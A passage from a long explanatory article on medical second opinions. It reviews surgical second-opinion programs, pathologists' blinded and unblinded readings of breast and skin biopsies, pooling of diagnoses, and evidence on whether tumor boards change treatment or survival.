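This noise could reduce the amount of surgery but not increase it, because the programs sent patients to a second surgeon only when the first had recommended an operation. The second surgeon could stop a needless operation, or wrongly stop a useful one, but could not identify patients who needed surgery and weren't getting it.

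### Germany's independent second opinions

In Germany, a directive in force since December 2018 entitles patients with statutory health insurance to a free, independent second opinion before certain operations. It first covered hysterectomy and tonsil surgery, and now also covers shoulder arthroscopy, knee replacement, spinal surgery, and amputation for diabetic foot disease. The doctor who recommends the operation must tell the patient about this right at least ten days before the surgery.

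The second doctor must be a specialist with at least five years of full-time practice and must have either a Habilitation (the German qualification for university teaching) or a certificate as an examiner. According to Weyerstraß and colleagues, the rules also forbid the second doctor from benefiting financially from the patient.

Doctors who give the first opinion still worry about losing patients. In interviews for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany*, a gynecologist feared that patients who went elsewhere for a second opinion would stay with a larger, better-equipped clinic or a more likeable surgeon. Some doctors did not always tell patients about their right to a second opinion. The strict qualifications for giving second opinions also make these doctors scarce, and one rural specialist said the nearest was at least 100 kilometers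 away. The interviews covered only 22 specialists in Berlin and Brandenburg, so they can't show how common these problems are.

Medexo, the German company that confirmed only about a third of first recommendations, offers a partial test of how second doctors judge cases when they have little to gain from operating. Its specialists never met the patients, so they were unlikely to perform the surgery themselves. They agreed with the first doctor in 26% of knee cases, compared with 59% to 86% in earlier studies.

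The missing incentive may have contributed to this, but most of Medexo's patients had come because they wanted another view, and orthopedic problems often have several reasonable treatments. There is also little sign that the second opinions were better. About 60% of the patients who reported their choice had followed the second opinion, and they were no more satisfied with their treatment results than those who had not.

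### Why two surgeons can be no more accurate than one

*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Second Opinions for Surgical Decisions* (Clarke, 1985) checked surgeons' decisions against a set of correct answers, which most of the programs lacked. Clarke gave 50 expert surgeons six difficult hypothetical cases whose answers had been settled beforehand, and the surgeons were right 59% of the time. He then simulated second opinions by drawing at random from the same surgeons' answers, and tried two protocols for using them, which were right 54% and 60% of the time.

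Clarke also asked the surgeons for the information needed for a decision analysis, which weighs the possible outcomes of each choice by how likely and how desirable they are. The calculations were right 69% of the time. This suggests that the surgeons knew enough to do better than they did, but lost accuracy when they turned that knowledge into a verdict. However, the calculations would have had an advantage if whoever set the predetermined answers reasoned much as a decision analysis does.

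Clarke argued that the gain from second opinions is mathematically limited. For example, suppose a rule allows surgery only if two surgeons both recommend it, each surgeon is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will approve a needless operation only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the rule stops the other 96%. But both will approve a needed operation only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If half the patients need surgery, the rule is right in 80% of cases, the same as one surgeon alone.

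More generally, if each surgeon is right with probability p and a share n of the patients need surgery, the rule changes overall accuracy by p(1 − p)(1 − 2n). It therefore improves accuracy only if fewer than half of the patients need the operation. If the surgeons tend to make the same errors, the change is smaller, whether it is a gain or a loss. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients whose surgeons are each right 80% of the time.

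| Patients who need surgery | First surgeon recommends it | Nonconfirmation rate | Share of nonconfirmed operations that were needed | Correct decisions, one surgeon | Correct decisions, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 320 | 50% | 20% | 800 | 896 |
| 500 | 500 | 32% | 50% | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 680 | 24% | 80% | 800 | 704 |

The nonconfirmation rate in the bottom row is 24%, the same as McCarthy and Widmer's, yet four in five of the operations that the second surgeon did not confirm were needed. If the surgeons were right 90% of the time, the same rate would mean that only about a third were needed. A nonconfirmation rate, like a change rate, means little unless researchers know how accurate the surgeons are.

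The table counts both kinds of mistake equally, which may be unfair to the programs. If a needless operation could kill the patient and a needed one can be done later, it may be worth delaying several needed operations to prevent a single needless one. Such delays would be harder to justify for urgent or steadily worsening conditions.

Few programs required both surgeons to agree. Five of the 14 state Medicaid programs came close, by paying only if the second surgeon confirmed the operation. In the other programs, the patient decided. McCarthy's programs offered a free third opinion when the first two surgeons disagreed, but fewer than 500 patients used it in more than 128,000 second opinions. Even if the surgeons disagreed in only 14% of those cases, fewer than 3% of the disagreements went to a third surgeon.

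### Whether the programs reduced needless surgery

Several programs reported large falls in surgery. One study of the Massachusetts program found that the volume of the operations it covered fell by 20%. A draft federal report on the same program found no appreciable effect on patients' health in uncomplicated cases, according to staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging. If surgery fell by a fifth and patients were no worse off, many of the operations avoided were probably not worth having. These findings are better evidence for the programs than any nonconfirmation rate.

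Supporters credited much of the fall to a "sentinel effect", in which surgeons recommend fewer operations because they know a colleague will check. One of the German gynecologists expected the same effect, saying that doctors would reconsider a recommendation if they thought the patient might ask someone else. If this is right, the prospect of a second opinion can improve the first.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Michigan officials estimated that surgery rates for the seven operations in their Medicaid program had fallen by 35%. Around 1990, second surgeons there did not confirm 10.6% of operations, and half of those patients had the surgery anyway, so direct objections were preventing only about 5%. If the early years were similar, most of the fall came from a sentinel effect or from something unrelated to the program. In McCarthy's compulsory programs, second surgeons did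 not confirm 14% to 18% of operations, and two-thirds to 80% of those patients never had the surgery. These unperformed operations made up 9% to 14% of the total, while surgical claims fell by 10% to 18%, which leaves less for a sentinel effect to explain.

To separate a sentinel effect from a general change in medical practice, researchers would have needed to compare patients in the program with similar patients outside it. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the literature and found that every study had at least one important flaw. Some lacked an appropriate control group, some left out relevant costs or outcomes, and some were too small or too short. They concluded that the value of the programs "remains an open question". Barton and Newhouse (1989) presented an earlier version of the review in *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, as background for a report that Congress had ordered on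 how states control the use of Medicaid services.

The reported savings also shrank over time. Wisconsin at first claimed savings of $22 for every dollar it spent on its Medicaid second-opinion program. A second evaluation in 1985 found that the program only broke even, and a later one found that savings exceeded costs for only one of the two operations it examined. The HHS Office of Inspector General had urged the government in 1983 to require second opinions in both Medicare and Medicaid. In 1990, after reviewing the states' evaluations, it concluded that the evidence no longer supported a requirement, and it backed the government's plan to withdraw the one proposed for Medicaid.

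Michigan ended its program in October 1990, partly because so many patients had surgery despite the second surgeon's objection. State officials also thought that doctors had grown used to having their decisions reviewed and had changed how they practiced. Insurers had stopped promoting second opinions as a separate product because second surgeons now usually confirmed the operation, which left little money to save. Surgeons who expected a review may have stopped recommending operations that would fail it, which is called a sentinel effect, or second surgeons may have become reluctant to contradict a colleague. Either could explain the high rate of confirmation, and nobody had collected the data to tell them apart.

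Medicare still pays part of the cost of a second opinion before some nonemergency operations. It also covers a third opinion if the first two differ, according to its page *Second surgical opinions*.

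## Pathologists reading the same slides, with and without the first diagnosis

Researchers who studied referral clinics and surgery programs could seldom tell which of two doctors was right. Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, are easier to test. A slide keeps for years, so researchers can show it to dozens of pathologists who don't know each other's answers, then compare each answer with a diagnosis that experts settled beforehand.

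### How experts set the correct answers

Two American projects that shared several researchers tested pathologists this way, one on breast biopsies and the other on skin biopsies of moles and melanomas. For the breast project, *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used one slide from each of 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont. Three pathologists with long experience of breast disease each diagnosed every case independently. They then reached a consensus through a modified Delphi process, in which experts compare their answers and revise them in rounds.

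The panel's consensus diagnoses fell into four categories of increasing severity: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Then 115 practising pathologists from eight states each read a set of 60 slides, which produced 6,900 readings to compare with the panel's diagnoses.

In these studies, the "correct" diagnosis is the one a few experienced specialists agreed on. Elmore and colleagues considered using patients' later outcomes as the reference standard instead, but once a surgeon removes a suspicious lesion, no one can learn what it would have become.

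The test was harder than ordinary work. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, and a pathologist would normally have several slides per patient. The error rates are useful for comparing ways of getting a second opinion, but they overstate how often pathologists go wrong in practice.

### Second opinions on breast biopsies

Elmore and colleagues simulated second opinions by combining readings that 115 pathologists had made separately. They used every ordered trio of pathologists who had read the same slide, more than five million in all. If the first two readers agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reader decided between them, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle diagnosis.

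| Who got a second opinion | Cases misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 24.7% |
| Only cases the first reader called invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Cases where the first reader wanted one or the laboratory's policy required it | 19.2% |
| Every case | 18.1% |

Second opinions on every case reduced both kinds of error. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and diagnoses that were too mild fell from 14.8% to 12.1%. This is evidence that second opinions corrected errors, which can't be established from how often they changed the diagnosis. But every case needed a second reading, and about 30 in every 100 needed a third, because two pathologists chosen at random agreed on 70.4% of cases.

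Getting second readings only for invasive cancers barely improved accuracy, and the small improvement could easily have been chance. Single readers misclassified only 3.9% of the invasive cancers, so a second reader had few mistakes to find. Yet about two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second reviews, and most of those policies require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. A laboratory may want the check because treatment for invasive cancer is so drastic.

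The first readers had a fairly good idea of which cases were doubtful. They wanted a second opinion for 35% of their readings, and getting one only when they wanted it or policy required it gave most of the benefit of getting one for every reading. But second opinions also reduced errors in cases where the first reader had not wanted one, so first readers were confident in some of their mistakes.

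Atypia remained difficult to diagnose, with single readers misclassifying 52.2% of cases and the rate staying above 34% under every strategy. Even that improvement comes partly from the tie-breaking rule. If one reader calls a case benign, another calls it atypia and a third calls it DCIS, the middle answer is atypia, which is correct although only one reader chose it. All three readers gave different diagnoses in 12% of the trios for atypia cases.

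### Second opinions on moles and melanomas

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) used the same method for the skin project in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, with 240 biopsies and 187 pathologists who each read 48 slides. The pathologists chose from more than 50 diagnostic terms, according to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, and the researchers grouped these terms into five classes by the treatment each would call for. Three experienced pathologists, all of whom co-wrote the study, set the reference diagnoses.

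Single readers misclassified 47.9% of the cases. A second opinion on every case reduced this only to 44.8%, and all of the improvement came from a drop in overly severe diagnoses, from 6.3% to 3.1%. Diagnoses milder than the panel's stayed at about 42%, because majority voting does not correct an error that most readers share.

The table gives the share of cases misclassified under three arrangements.

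| Expert panel's diagnosis | One reader | Second opinion on every case | Second opinion only if the first reader saw thicker melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or mildly abnormal mole | 7.8% | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 75.3% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 59.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 57.2% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9% | 26.0% | 33.6% |
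| All cases | 47.9% | 44.8% | 48.0% |

The rule in the last column is close to one that laboratories use, since they most often require second opinions for the most serious diagnoses. It made results worse for thicker melanomas, because nobody checked when the first reader missed the melanoma, and two colleagues could outvote her when she caught it. A program that reviews only one kind of answer can remove that answer but never add it, as with the surgical programs that reviewed only recommendations to operate.

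These figures also give an estimate of how often pathologists missed the same thick melanomas. The rule in the last column raised the error rate by 5.7 percentage points, which must be the share of trios in which the first reader was right and the other two were wrong. The one correct reader could be any of the three, so exactly two were wrong in about three times that share, or 17.1% of trios. With second opinions on every case, the final answer was wrong whenever at least two readers were, which happened 26.0% of the time, so all three must have been wrong in the remaining 8.9%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

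Any two readers were therefore both wrong in about 14.6% of cases (5.7% plus 8.9%), which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.34. A second reader correctly diagnosed about 72% of these melanomas overall, but only about 48% of those the first reader had missed. The pathologists had not discussed the cases or seen each other's answers. They made the same mistakes because some melanomas are hard for everyone to recognise on a single slide, which blinding cannot change.

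### How much the consultant's expertise matters

In the skin study, who gave the second opinion mattered more than whether anyone gave one. Piepkorn and colleagues compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have extra training or certification in skin pathology. The third reader in each row below took part only if the first two disagreed.

| First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Cases misclassified |
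|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | none | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Dermatopathologist | 46.0% |
| General | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 40.7% |
| Dermatopathologist | none | none | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 36.7% |

General pathologists' error rate fell by 12 percentage points when they consulted dermatopathologists, but by less than three when they consulted other general pathologists. A single dermatopathologist was as accurate as a general pathologist who consulted up to two dermatopathologists. A laboratory that could send every difficult mole to a dermatopathologist would therefore get the same accuracy from one reading.

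Experience had a similar effect in the breast study. Pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week misclassified 21.5% of cases when reading alone, compared with 26.4% for the others. When all the readers came from the high-volume group, second opinions lowered the rate to 14.3%, the lowest of any strategy.

The dermatopathologists' advantage may partly reflect their sharing the panel's outlook. They gave diagnoses more severe than the panel's about as often as general pathologists did, so their whole advantage came from giving fewer milder ones. According to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, dermatopathologists are more likely than surgical pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma, which may contribute to overdiagnosis. It also describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread slides from 20 years earlier without knowing the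 original diagnosis. They classified as melanoma about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called moles. If experts' standards have shifted that much, some "errors" on borderline lesions are disagreements about where to set the threshold for diagnosis.

### What happens when the second reader knows the first diagnosis

Every reader in these simulations was blinded to the first diagnosis, but consultants usually know it. Elmore and colleagues tested the effect of knowing it in a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists and 90 skin biopsies, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022).

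Each dermatopathologist first read a set of 18 slides with no information about earlier diagnoses. At least 12 months later, they read the same slides again. The researchers didn't tell them that the slides were the same, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random selection of cases, they saw a real diagnosis by another dermatopathologist, always either more severe or less severe than their own first reading. For the rest, the researchers said that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 interpretations.

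The trial needed a control condition because pathologists also change their minds unprompted. The researchers counted how often readers made a more or less severe diagnosis the second time when they saw another diagnosis, and divided this by how often they moved in the same direction when they didn't. A ratio of 1 would mean the earlier diagnosis had no effect. The ratios for all readers come from the trial's report, and those for the subgroups come from The Hospitalist (2022).

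| Readings | Moved up after seeing a more severe diagnosis | Moved down after seeing a less severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Reader's first diagnosis was correct | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| Reader's first diagnosis was incorrect | 1.46 | 1.32 |

Dermatopathologists were about 50% more likely to give a more severe diagnosis if they had seen a more severe one, and nearly 40% more likely to give a milder diagnosis if they had seen a milder one. Those who had been right the first time were almost twice as likely to change their correct diagnosis to a more severe one. This last estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.93), but even the low end is a substantial effect.

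Before the trial, 31% of the participants had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. They moved down about as readily as those who said they were "somewhat influenced". Their ratio for moving up was 1.29, compared with 1.64 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem by choosing consultants who say they ignore the first report.

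The trial provides strong evidence that knowing the first diagnosis makes a second opinion less independent, but weaker evidence that it makes second opinions less accurate overall. The researchers always showed readers a diagnosis that differed from their own earlier one, so readers who had been right the first time saw a wrong diagnosis. Readers who had been wrong sometimes saw the correct one, and following it would have helped them. In ordinary practice, the first diagnosis would also often agree with the second reader's own view. Two readers in the 2019 skin study chose the same class in 54.8% of cases.

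The size of the effect could also differ outside the trial. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suspected it was so large because these biopsies are especially hard to diagnose, though she added that hard cases most need second opinions. On the other hand, the readers were experienced specialists who knew they were in a study. According to AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022), some may also have kept notes from the first round, which would have made it easier for them to repeat their original answers.

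### Why an equally accurate second opinion can be worth less

Deferring to a colleague can make a second opinion less useful without making the second doctor less accurate. Two doctors who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors disagree in 32 cases out of 100, and each is right in half of these. If the second doctor sees the first diagnosis and defers in a quarter of the disagreements, whoever is right, she drops four correct answers and four wrong ones, so she is still right 80% of the time.

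But both doctors are now wrong in 8 cases instead of 4, and because they agree in those cases, nobody is likely to ask for a third opinion. When the doctors agree, they are right 89% of the time, down from 94%. If two doctors each err with probability p, their errors would otherwise be independent, and the second gives way in a share s of their disagreements, then the chance that both err is p² + sp(1 − p) and the error correlation is s. Even an excellent consultant who gives way half the time has an error correlation of 0.5 with the first doctor.

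### Surgeons who followed and oncologists who kept quiet

A first opinion can also affect treatment recommendations, as it did among the orthopedic surgeons in the Israeli experiment by Vashitz and colleagues. The effect on the surgeons appeared in four of the eight cases when each case was examined separately. More experienced doctors were no less susceptible than others in either specialty.

The surgeons seemed to follow their colleagues more than the neurologists did, but the difference could be due to chance. The odds ratio was 1.44 for the surgeons (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.85) and 1.09 for the neurologists (0.81 to 1.46). If the specialties didn't differ, a gap this large would still turn up about one time in six. The cases also had no reference standard, so nobody knows whether the surgeons who followed the other doctor chose worse treatments.

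A doctor can also form an independent opinion and then withhold part of it from the patient, as the Dutch specialists did when they left out small discrepancies to protect referring colleagues. In another Dutch study that Jahanzeb describes, involving 24 specialists, about 74% of the feedback on referring oncologists confirmed or defended them. Many of those oncologists presumably deserved the support, but patients couldn't tell whether it was deserved or given out of loyalty.

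Israeli doctors described stronger pressure inside hospitals. Many of those interviewed for *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions* accepted that patients could seek a second opinion elsewhere but considered it forbidden to give one on a colleague's patient within the same hospital. Some called this a "collegial taboo". The interviews can't show how often such loyalty changes what patients hear, but they suggest that the second doctor's workplace matters.

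Blinding helps with this only if the doctor files her diagnosis before she learns whom she is contradicting. Otherwise, she can soften it unnoticed before she speaks to the patient.

### Judge blind first, then compare

Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, accepted that first reports can bias second readers but objected to always withholding them. He told The Hospitalist that the first report may contain critical information and that whether to withhold it should depend on the case. Most of the trial's participants also preferred to see the first report.

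Information from outside the slide appears to change how pathologists read it. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel read 99 skin lesions from the tissue alone and later with clinical information as well. The number of cases on which every panelist agreed rose from 36 to 51, while the number with a consensus diagnosis rose only from 89 to 91. More agreement doesn't always mean more accuracy, since clinical information can mislead a whole panel in the same direction. But a pathologist who doesn't know where on the body a mole grew, or how it has changed, is missing evidence that the first doctor had.

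This is a good reason to give the second reader the clinical facts. The first doctor's diagnosis is a conclusion drawn from those facts, and the second reader can do without it at first. A laboratory could remove the diagnosis from the referral and leave everything else in.

The first diagnosis is also evidence. A pathologist who learns that an equally good colleague disagrees should become less sure of her own answer, so some of the changes in diagnosis in the 2022 trial may have been sensible. But a patient or surgeon who then treats her opinion as separate confirmation of the first is counting the first doctor's judgment twice.

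Elmore's proposal answers most of Guo's objection. She suggested that consultants examine the slide "at least initially" without the first report. The consultant could write down a diagnosis, then read the report and record any change and the reason for it. Whoever makes the decision would then have both an independent judgment and one informed by the first report. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* similarly recommends that, in legal disputes over a diagnosis, an expert first assess the case without knowing how it turned out.

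In both the breast and skin studies, the expert panel members each read the slides alone before discussing them. About half the pathologists in the breast project said they typically hid their own diagnosis from a second reviewer, so blinding is evidently practical in many laboratories. The 2022 trial compared readers who saw an earlier diagnosis with readers who didn't, but it did not test whether reading blind and then comparing diagnoses produces better final diagnoses than either approach.

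### When several readers do better than the best one

Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied when combining doctors' independent judgments works, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes the two rules they tried in 2016, which were to adopt the majority's diagnosis or that of the most confident doctor.

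Groups of doctors beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, combining their answers gave worse results than using the best doctor's answer. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability.

To see why, suppose three readers answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. The best reader is right 90% of the time, and the other two are as accurate as each other.

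| Accuracy of each of the other two | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% |

The majority overrules the best reader whenever the other two agree against her, which helps only if they are more likely to be right than she is in those cases. If the three readers err independently, this is true when the product of the other two's odds of being right is higher than her odds. She is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. A reader who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so two such readers who agree against her are exactly as likely to be right as she is. If the other two tend to make the same errors, they have to be more accurate than this for their joint vote to deserve more weight than hers.

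Pooling also makes it matter less which doctor a patient happens to get. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that combining five experts' decisions cut the variation in sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, by 52% for breast cancer and 54% for skin cancer. In the two pathology simulations, second opinions also raised diagnostic agreement, from 70.4% to 79.3% for breast biopsies and from 54.8% to 64.3% for skin. But the skin diagnoses were scarcely more accurate, so the greater consistency partly meant that more patients would get the same wrong diagnosis.

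Pooling the judgments of less expert doctors sometimes makes up for their lack of expertise. In the online cases Barnett and colleagues studied, groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists working in their own fields. In the skin study, however, the pooled readings of three general pathologists were still far worse than those of one dermatopathologist. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Barnett's doctors had to think of possible diseases, so one doctor could add a diagnosis the others had overlooked. The general pathologists were sorting lesions by severity and mostly erred in the same direction.

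To apply Kurvers's findings, a hospital would have to know how accurate its doctors are, and few hospitals test their pathologists on 60 slides with known answers. Workload is easier to check but is only a rough guide to accuracy. The high-volume breast pathologists misclassified about five percentage points fewer cases than their colleagues, a gap small enough that pooling the two groups' diagnoses could still improve accuracy.

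## Tumor boards: advice reached in a meeting

In the pathology studies, each doctor answered the same question without hearing the others' answers. At a tumor board, specialists meet, usually weekly, to discuss each cancer patient and agree on a recommendation. In Britain, these are called multidisciplinary team meetings, and policy requires them for cancer care. They have also become common in many other countries.

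### What happens in the meeting

*The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) describes how the breast tumor board at the Medical University of South Carolina handles women diagnosed with cancer at another hospital. The board includes surgeons, medical oncologists (who treat cancer with drugs), radiation oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, a genetic counselor and nurses. Breast pathologists re-examine the slides, and breast radiologists review the scans in a separate conference. The doctor who received the referral, usually a surgeon, presents the patient to the board.

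For *In Absentia* (2015), Hahlweg, Hoffmann and colleagues observed 15 tumor boards at a university hospital in Hamburg. Most met in a room with four rows of chairs facing a wall, and senior doctors usually sat in the front row. One doctor briefly went through the patient's diagnoses, other illnesses and earlier treatment while the scans were shown on the wall. After some discussion, the board recommended a treatment or more tests, and at most boards a doctor chosen in advance entered this in the patient's medical record. The boards spent 4.5 minutes per patient on average, but one prostate board got through 55 patients in 15 minutes, or about 16 seconds each.

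Most people in the room see the scans for a minute or two but rely on the radiologist to interpret them. They usually have only the pathologist's account of the slides and the presenter's account of everything else, and the patient isn't there. For *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management* (2018), Gandamihardja, Soukup and colleagues watched a London breast team discuss 346 patients. In 21% of cases, nobody on the team had seen the patient before the meeting.

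The written recommendation leaves out much of the discussion. The Hamburg doctors often considered more than one reasonable treatment, but the observers noted that the record listed more than one in only three of 168 cases. Someone who reads the record later can't tell whether the board was unanimous or badly split.

### Why fourteen doctors are not fourteen opinions

The British health department defines a multidisciplinary team as people who are "each able to contribute independently" to decisions about a patient. Each member may be free to speak, but their judgments aren't independent in the way blinded readings are, because they all hear the same presentation, which may include the presenter's own plan, and later speakers have heard the earlier ones. The Hamburg boards averaged 14 doctors, but their agreement counts for much less than 14 separate opinions would.

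The specialists also answer different questions. A pathologist identifies the tumor, a radiologist judges how far it has spread, and a surgeon decides whether to remove it. Suppose the right plan depends on all three being right, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then all three will be right in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ten more doctors in the audience won't raise this figure unless one of them notices a mistake.

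Discussion at a tumor board can help specialists notice when their findings conflict. If a radiologist sees a large mass and the pathologist reports a harmless sample, they may realise that the needle missed the tumor. A radiation oncologist can also suggest a treatment that the surgeon hadn't considered. Unlike in multiple advocacy, the people who argue at a tumor board also make the recommendation.

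These benefits depend on people speaking up, and some boards discourage it. Hahlweg and colleagues saw doctors at some Hamburg boards ask for one another's views and check that they had understood. At others, only one or a few senior doctors took part. Sometimes the board just approved what the presenter had already decided, in one case with the head physician.

### Changes from fresh readings and changes from discussion

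Garcia and colleagues found that the South Carolina review changed the diagnosis for 30 of 70 breast cancer patients, or 43%. In 16 of them, new biopsies found additional cancer, including five cases of spread to the lymph nodes under the arm. In the other 14, the pathologists read the original slides differently, although six of those changes concerned only the tumor's grade or size.

The newly found cancers are stronger evidence of improvement than most of the changed diagnoses, because they rest on new tissue samples rather than a second reading of old ones. Twelve of the 70 women had never had an ultrasound of the armpit, and the scan led doctors to all five cases of spread. But only six of the 70 got their first opinion at an academic medical center, and about a third came from areas short of medical services. A board that reviewed patients from better-equipped hospitals would probably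 find less.

Very little of the 43% depended on discussion. Specialist radiologists and pathologists could probably have made all 30 changes by re-examining the material and ordering tests, without a meeting. The board also identified 11 women who qualified for genetic testing but hadn't been offered it, which someone with a checklist could have done. None of the tests found a mutation known to be harmful. The researchers did not measure whether treatment changed, because many of the first doctors' records didn't state a clear plan.

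Newman, Guest and colleagues (2006) did separate the two sources of change in *Changes in Surgical Management Resulting from Case Review at a Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*. They followed 149 patients who came to the University of Michigan after being diagnosed with breast cancer elsewhere. The board recommended different surgery for 77 of them (52%).

| Reason for recommending different surgery | Share of the 149 patients |
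|---|---|
| New reading of the scans | 11% |
| New reading of the slides | 9% |
| Discussion among specialists, with no new reading behind the change | 34% |
| Any of these | 52% |

The radiologists changed their reading of the scans for 45% of patients, and the pathologists changed their reading of the slides for 29%, but most of the new readings did not affect the surgery. Among patients whose surgical plan changed, nearly two-thirds had it changed because of the discussion. This is the best evidence here that meetings change advice, but it compares the board with the first hospital's doctors, and a single Michigan surgeon might have recommended many of the same operations. To isolate the effect of the meeting, the researchers would have needed each specialist's recommendation from before it began. They also had no reference standard for judging which plan was better.

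Later studies differ widely on how often a board's discussion leads to changes. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies, only six of which dealt with how a board's performance affects patients' care. One of the six found that discussion changed treatment in 10.6% of lung cancer cases, and another reported changes in 72.2% of cases, mainly because radiologists had re-evaluated the scans. In a third, plans changed in 25.1% of cases, usually because the board wanted more tests.

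In another study in the review, plans changed more often when the presenting doctor had less than 15 years' experience. Less experienced doctors may bring weaker plans, or their colleagues may be more willing to contradict them. The first explanation would suggest that boards check senior doctors properly and the second that they don't, but a count of changes can't show which is right.

### Survival in Glasgow

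It is harder to tell whether these changes help patients live longer. The best-known evidence that they do is *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012). In 1995, Greater Glasgow's health board introduced team care for breast cancer at all its hospitals, while neighboring parts of western Scotland did not. The study compared 13,722 women diagnosed before and after the change. The table shows the share who had not died of breast cancer five years after diagnosis.

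| Date of diagnosis | Greater Glasgow | Neighboring areas |
|---|---|---|
| January 1990 to September 1995 | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| October 1995 to December 2000 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Increase in percentage points | 7.9 | 2.3 |

Before the reform, breast cancer mortality was 11% higher in Glasgow than in the neighboring areas, and afterwards it was 18% lower, adjusted for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis. Glasgow's mortality relative to its neighbors therefore fell by about 26% (0.82 ÷ 1.11 = 0.74). Better drugs and earlier diagnosis can't easily explain this, since the neighboring areas should have benefited from them too.

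The meetings were only one part of the reform. Greater Glasgow also stopped surgeons who operated on few breast cancer patients from treating the disease. It put each of its five new teams under a surgeon who did more than 50 breast cancer operations a year. It gave the teams written guidelines and audited their work, and their leaders regularly discussed the results with the director of public health. Before the reform, five-year survival at the worst Glasgow hospital in the analysis was 36.7%. Afterwards, the five remaining hospitals had rates between 78.5% and 80.2%. Moving patients away from the worst hospitals would have raised average survival even without the meetings.

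Kesson and colleagues argue that specialist surgeons alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because earlier research had linked them to only an 11–17% lower risk of death and some Glasgow women were already treated by one before 1995. This is reasonable, but the guidelines and audits remain possible causes. The fall in breast cancer mortality was statistically significant only among women aged 65 or older. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may have given doctors more confidence to treat older women actively, and that could have happened without weekly discussions. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the reform, since one had written the guidelines and another had been the director of public health.

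### No clear effect in American veterans' hospitals

In *Do tumor boards improve quality cancer care*, Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) found almost no benefit. They surveyed 138 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a quarter of which had no tumor board, and compared them on 27 measures of treatment and survival. Survival was nearly the same with and without a board, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care*.

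| Survival | No board | One general board | Board for that cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer, three years | 57.5% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| Rectal cancer, three years | 52.5% | 56.2% | 54.6% |
| Non–small cell lung cancer, one year | 41.3% | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Small cell lung cancer, one year | 25.2% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

Seven of the 27 measures differed significantly between hospitals with and without boards. That is more than the one or two expected by chance, but several of the seven differences favored hospitals without boards. Only one difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many measures. It was in the share of patients with small cell lung cancer that had not spread widely who received both chemotherapy and radiation, which was 28% at hospitals without a board and about 62% at hospitals with one. This treatment needs two kinds of specialist to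 work together, so a meeting could plausibly help.

The study could easily have missed a real benefit. Keating and colleagues measured whether a hospital had a board, so their averages may include patients whom no board discussed. If a board discussed a third of patients and raised their survival by six percentage points, the hospital's average would rise by only two points, about the size of the differences for colon cancer. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but hospitals with boards may have had different staff or equipment. ecancer's *Tumour boards linked to little association with effects on cancer care* reports an editorial's suggestion that boards matter less in a large, integrated system like the one studied than in smaller centers.

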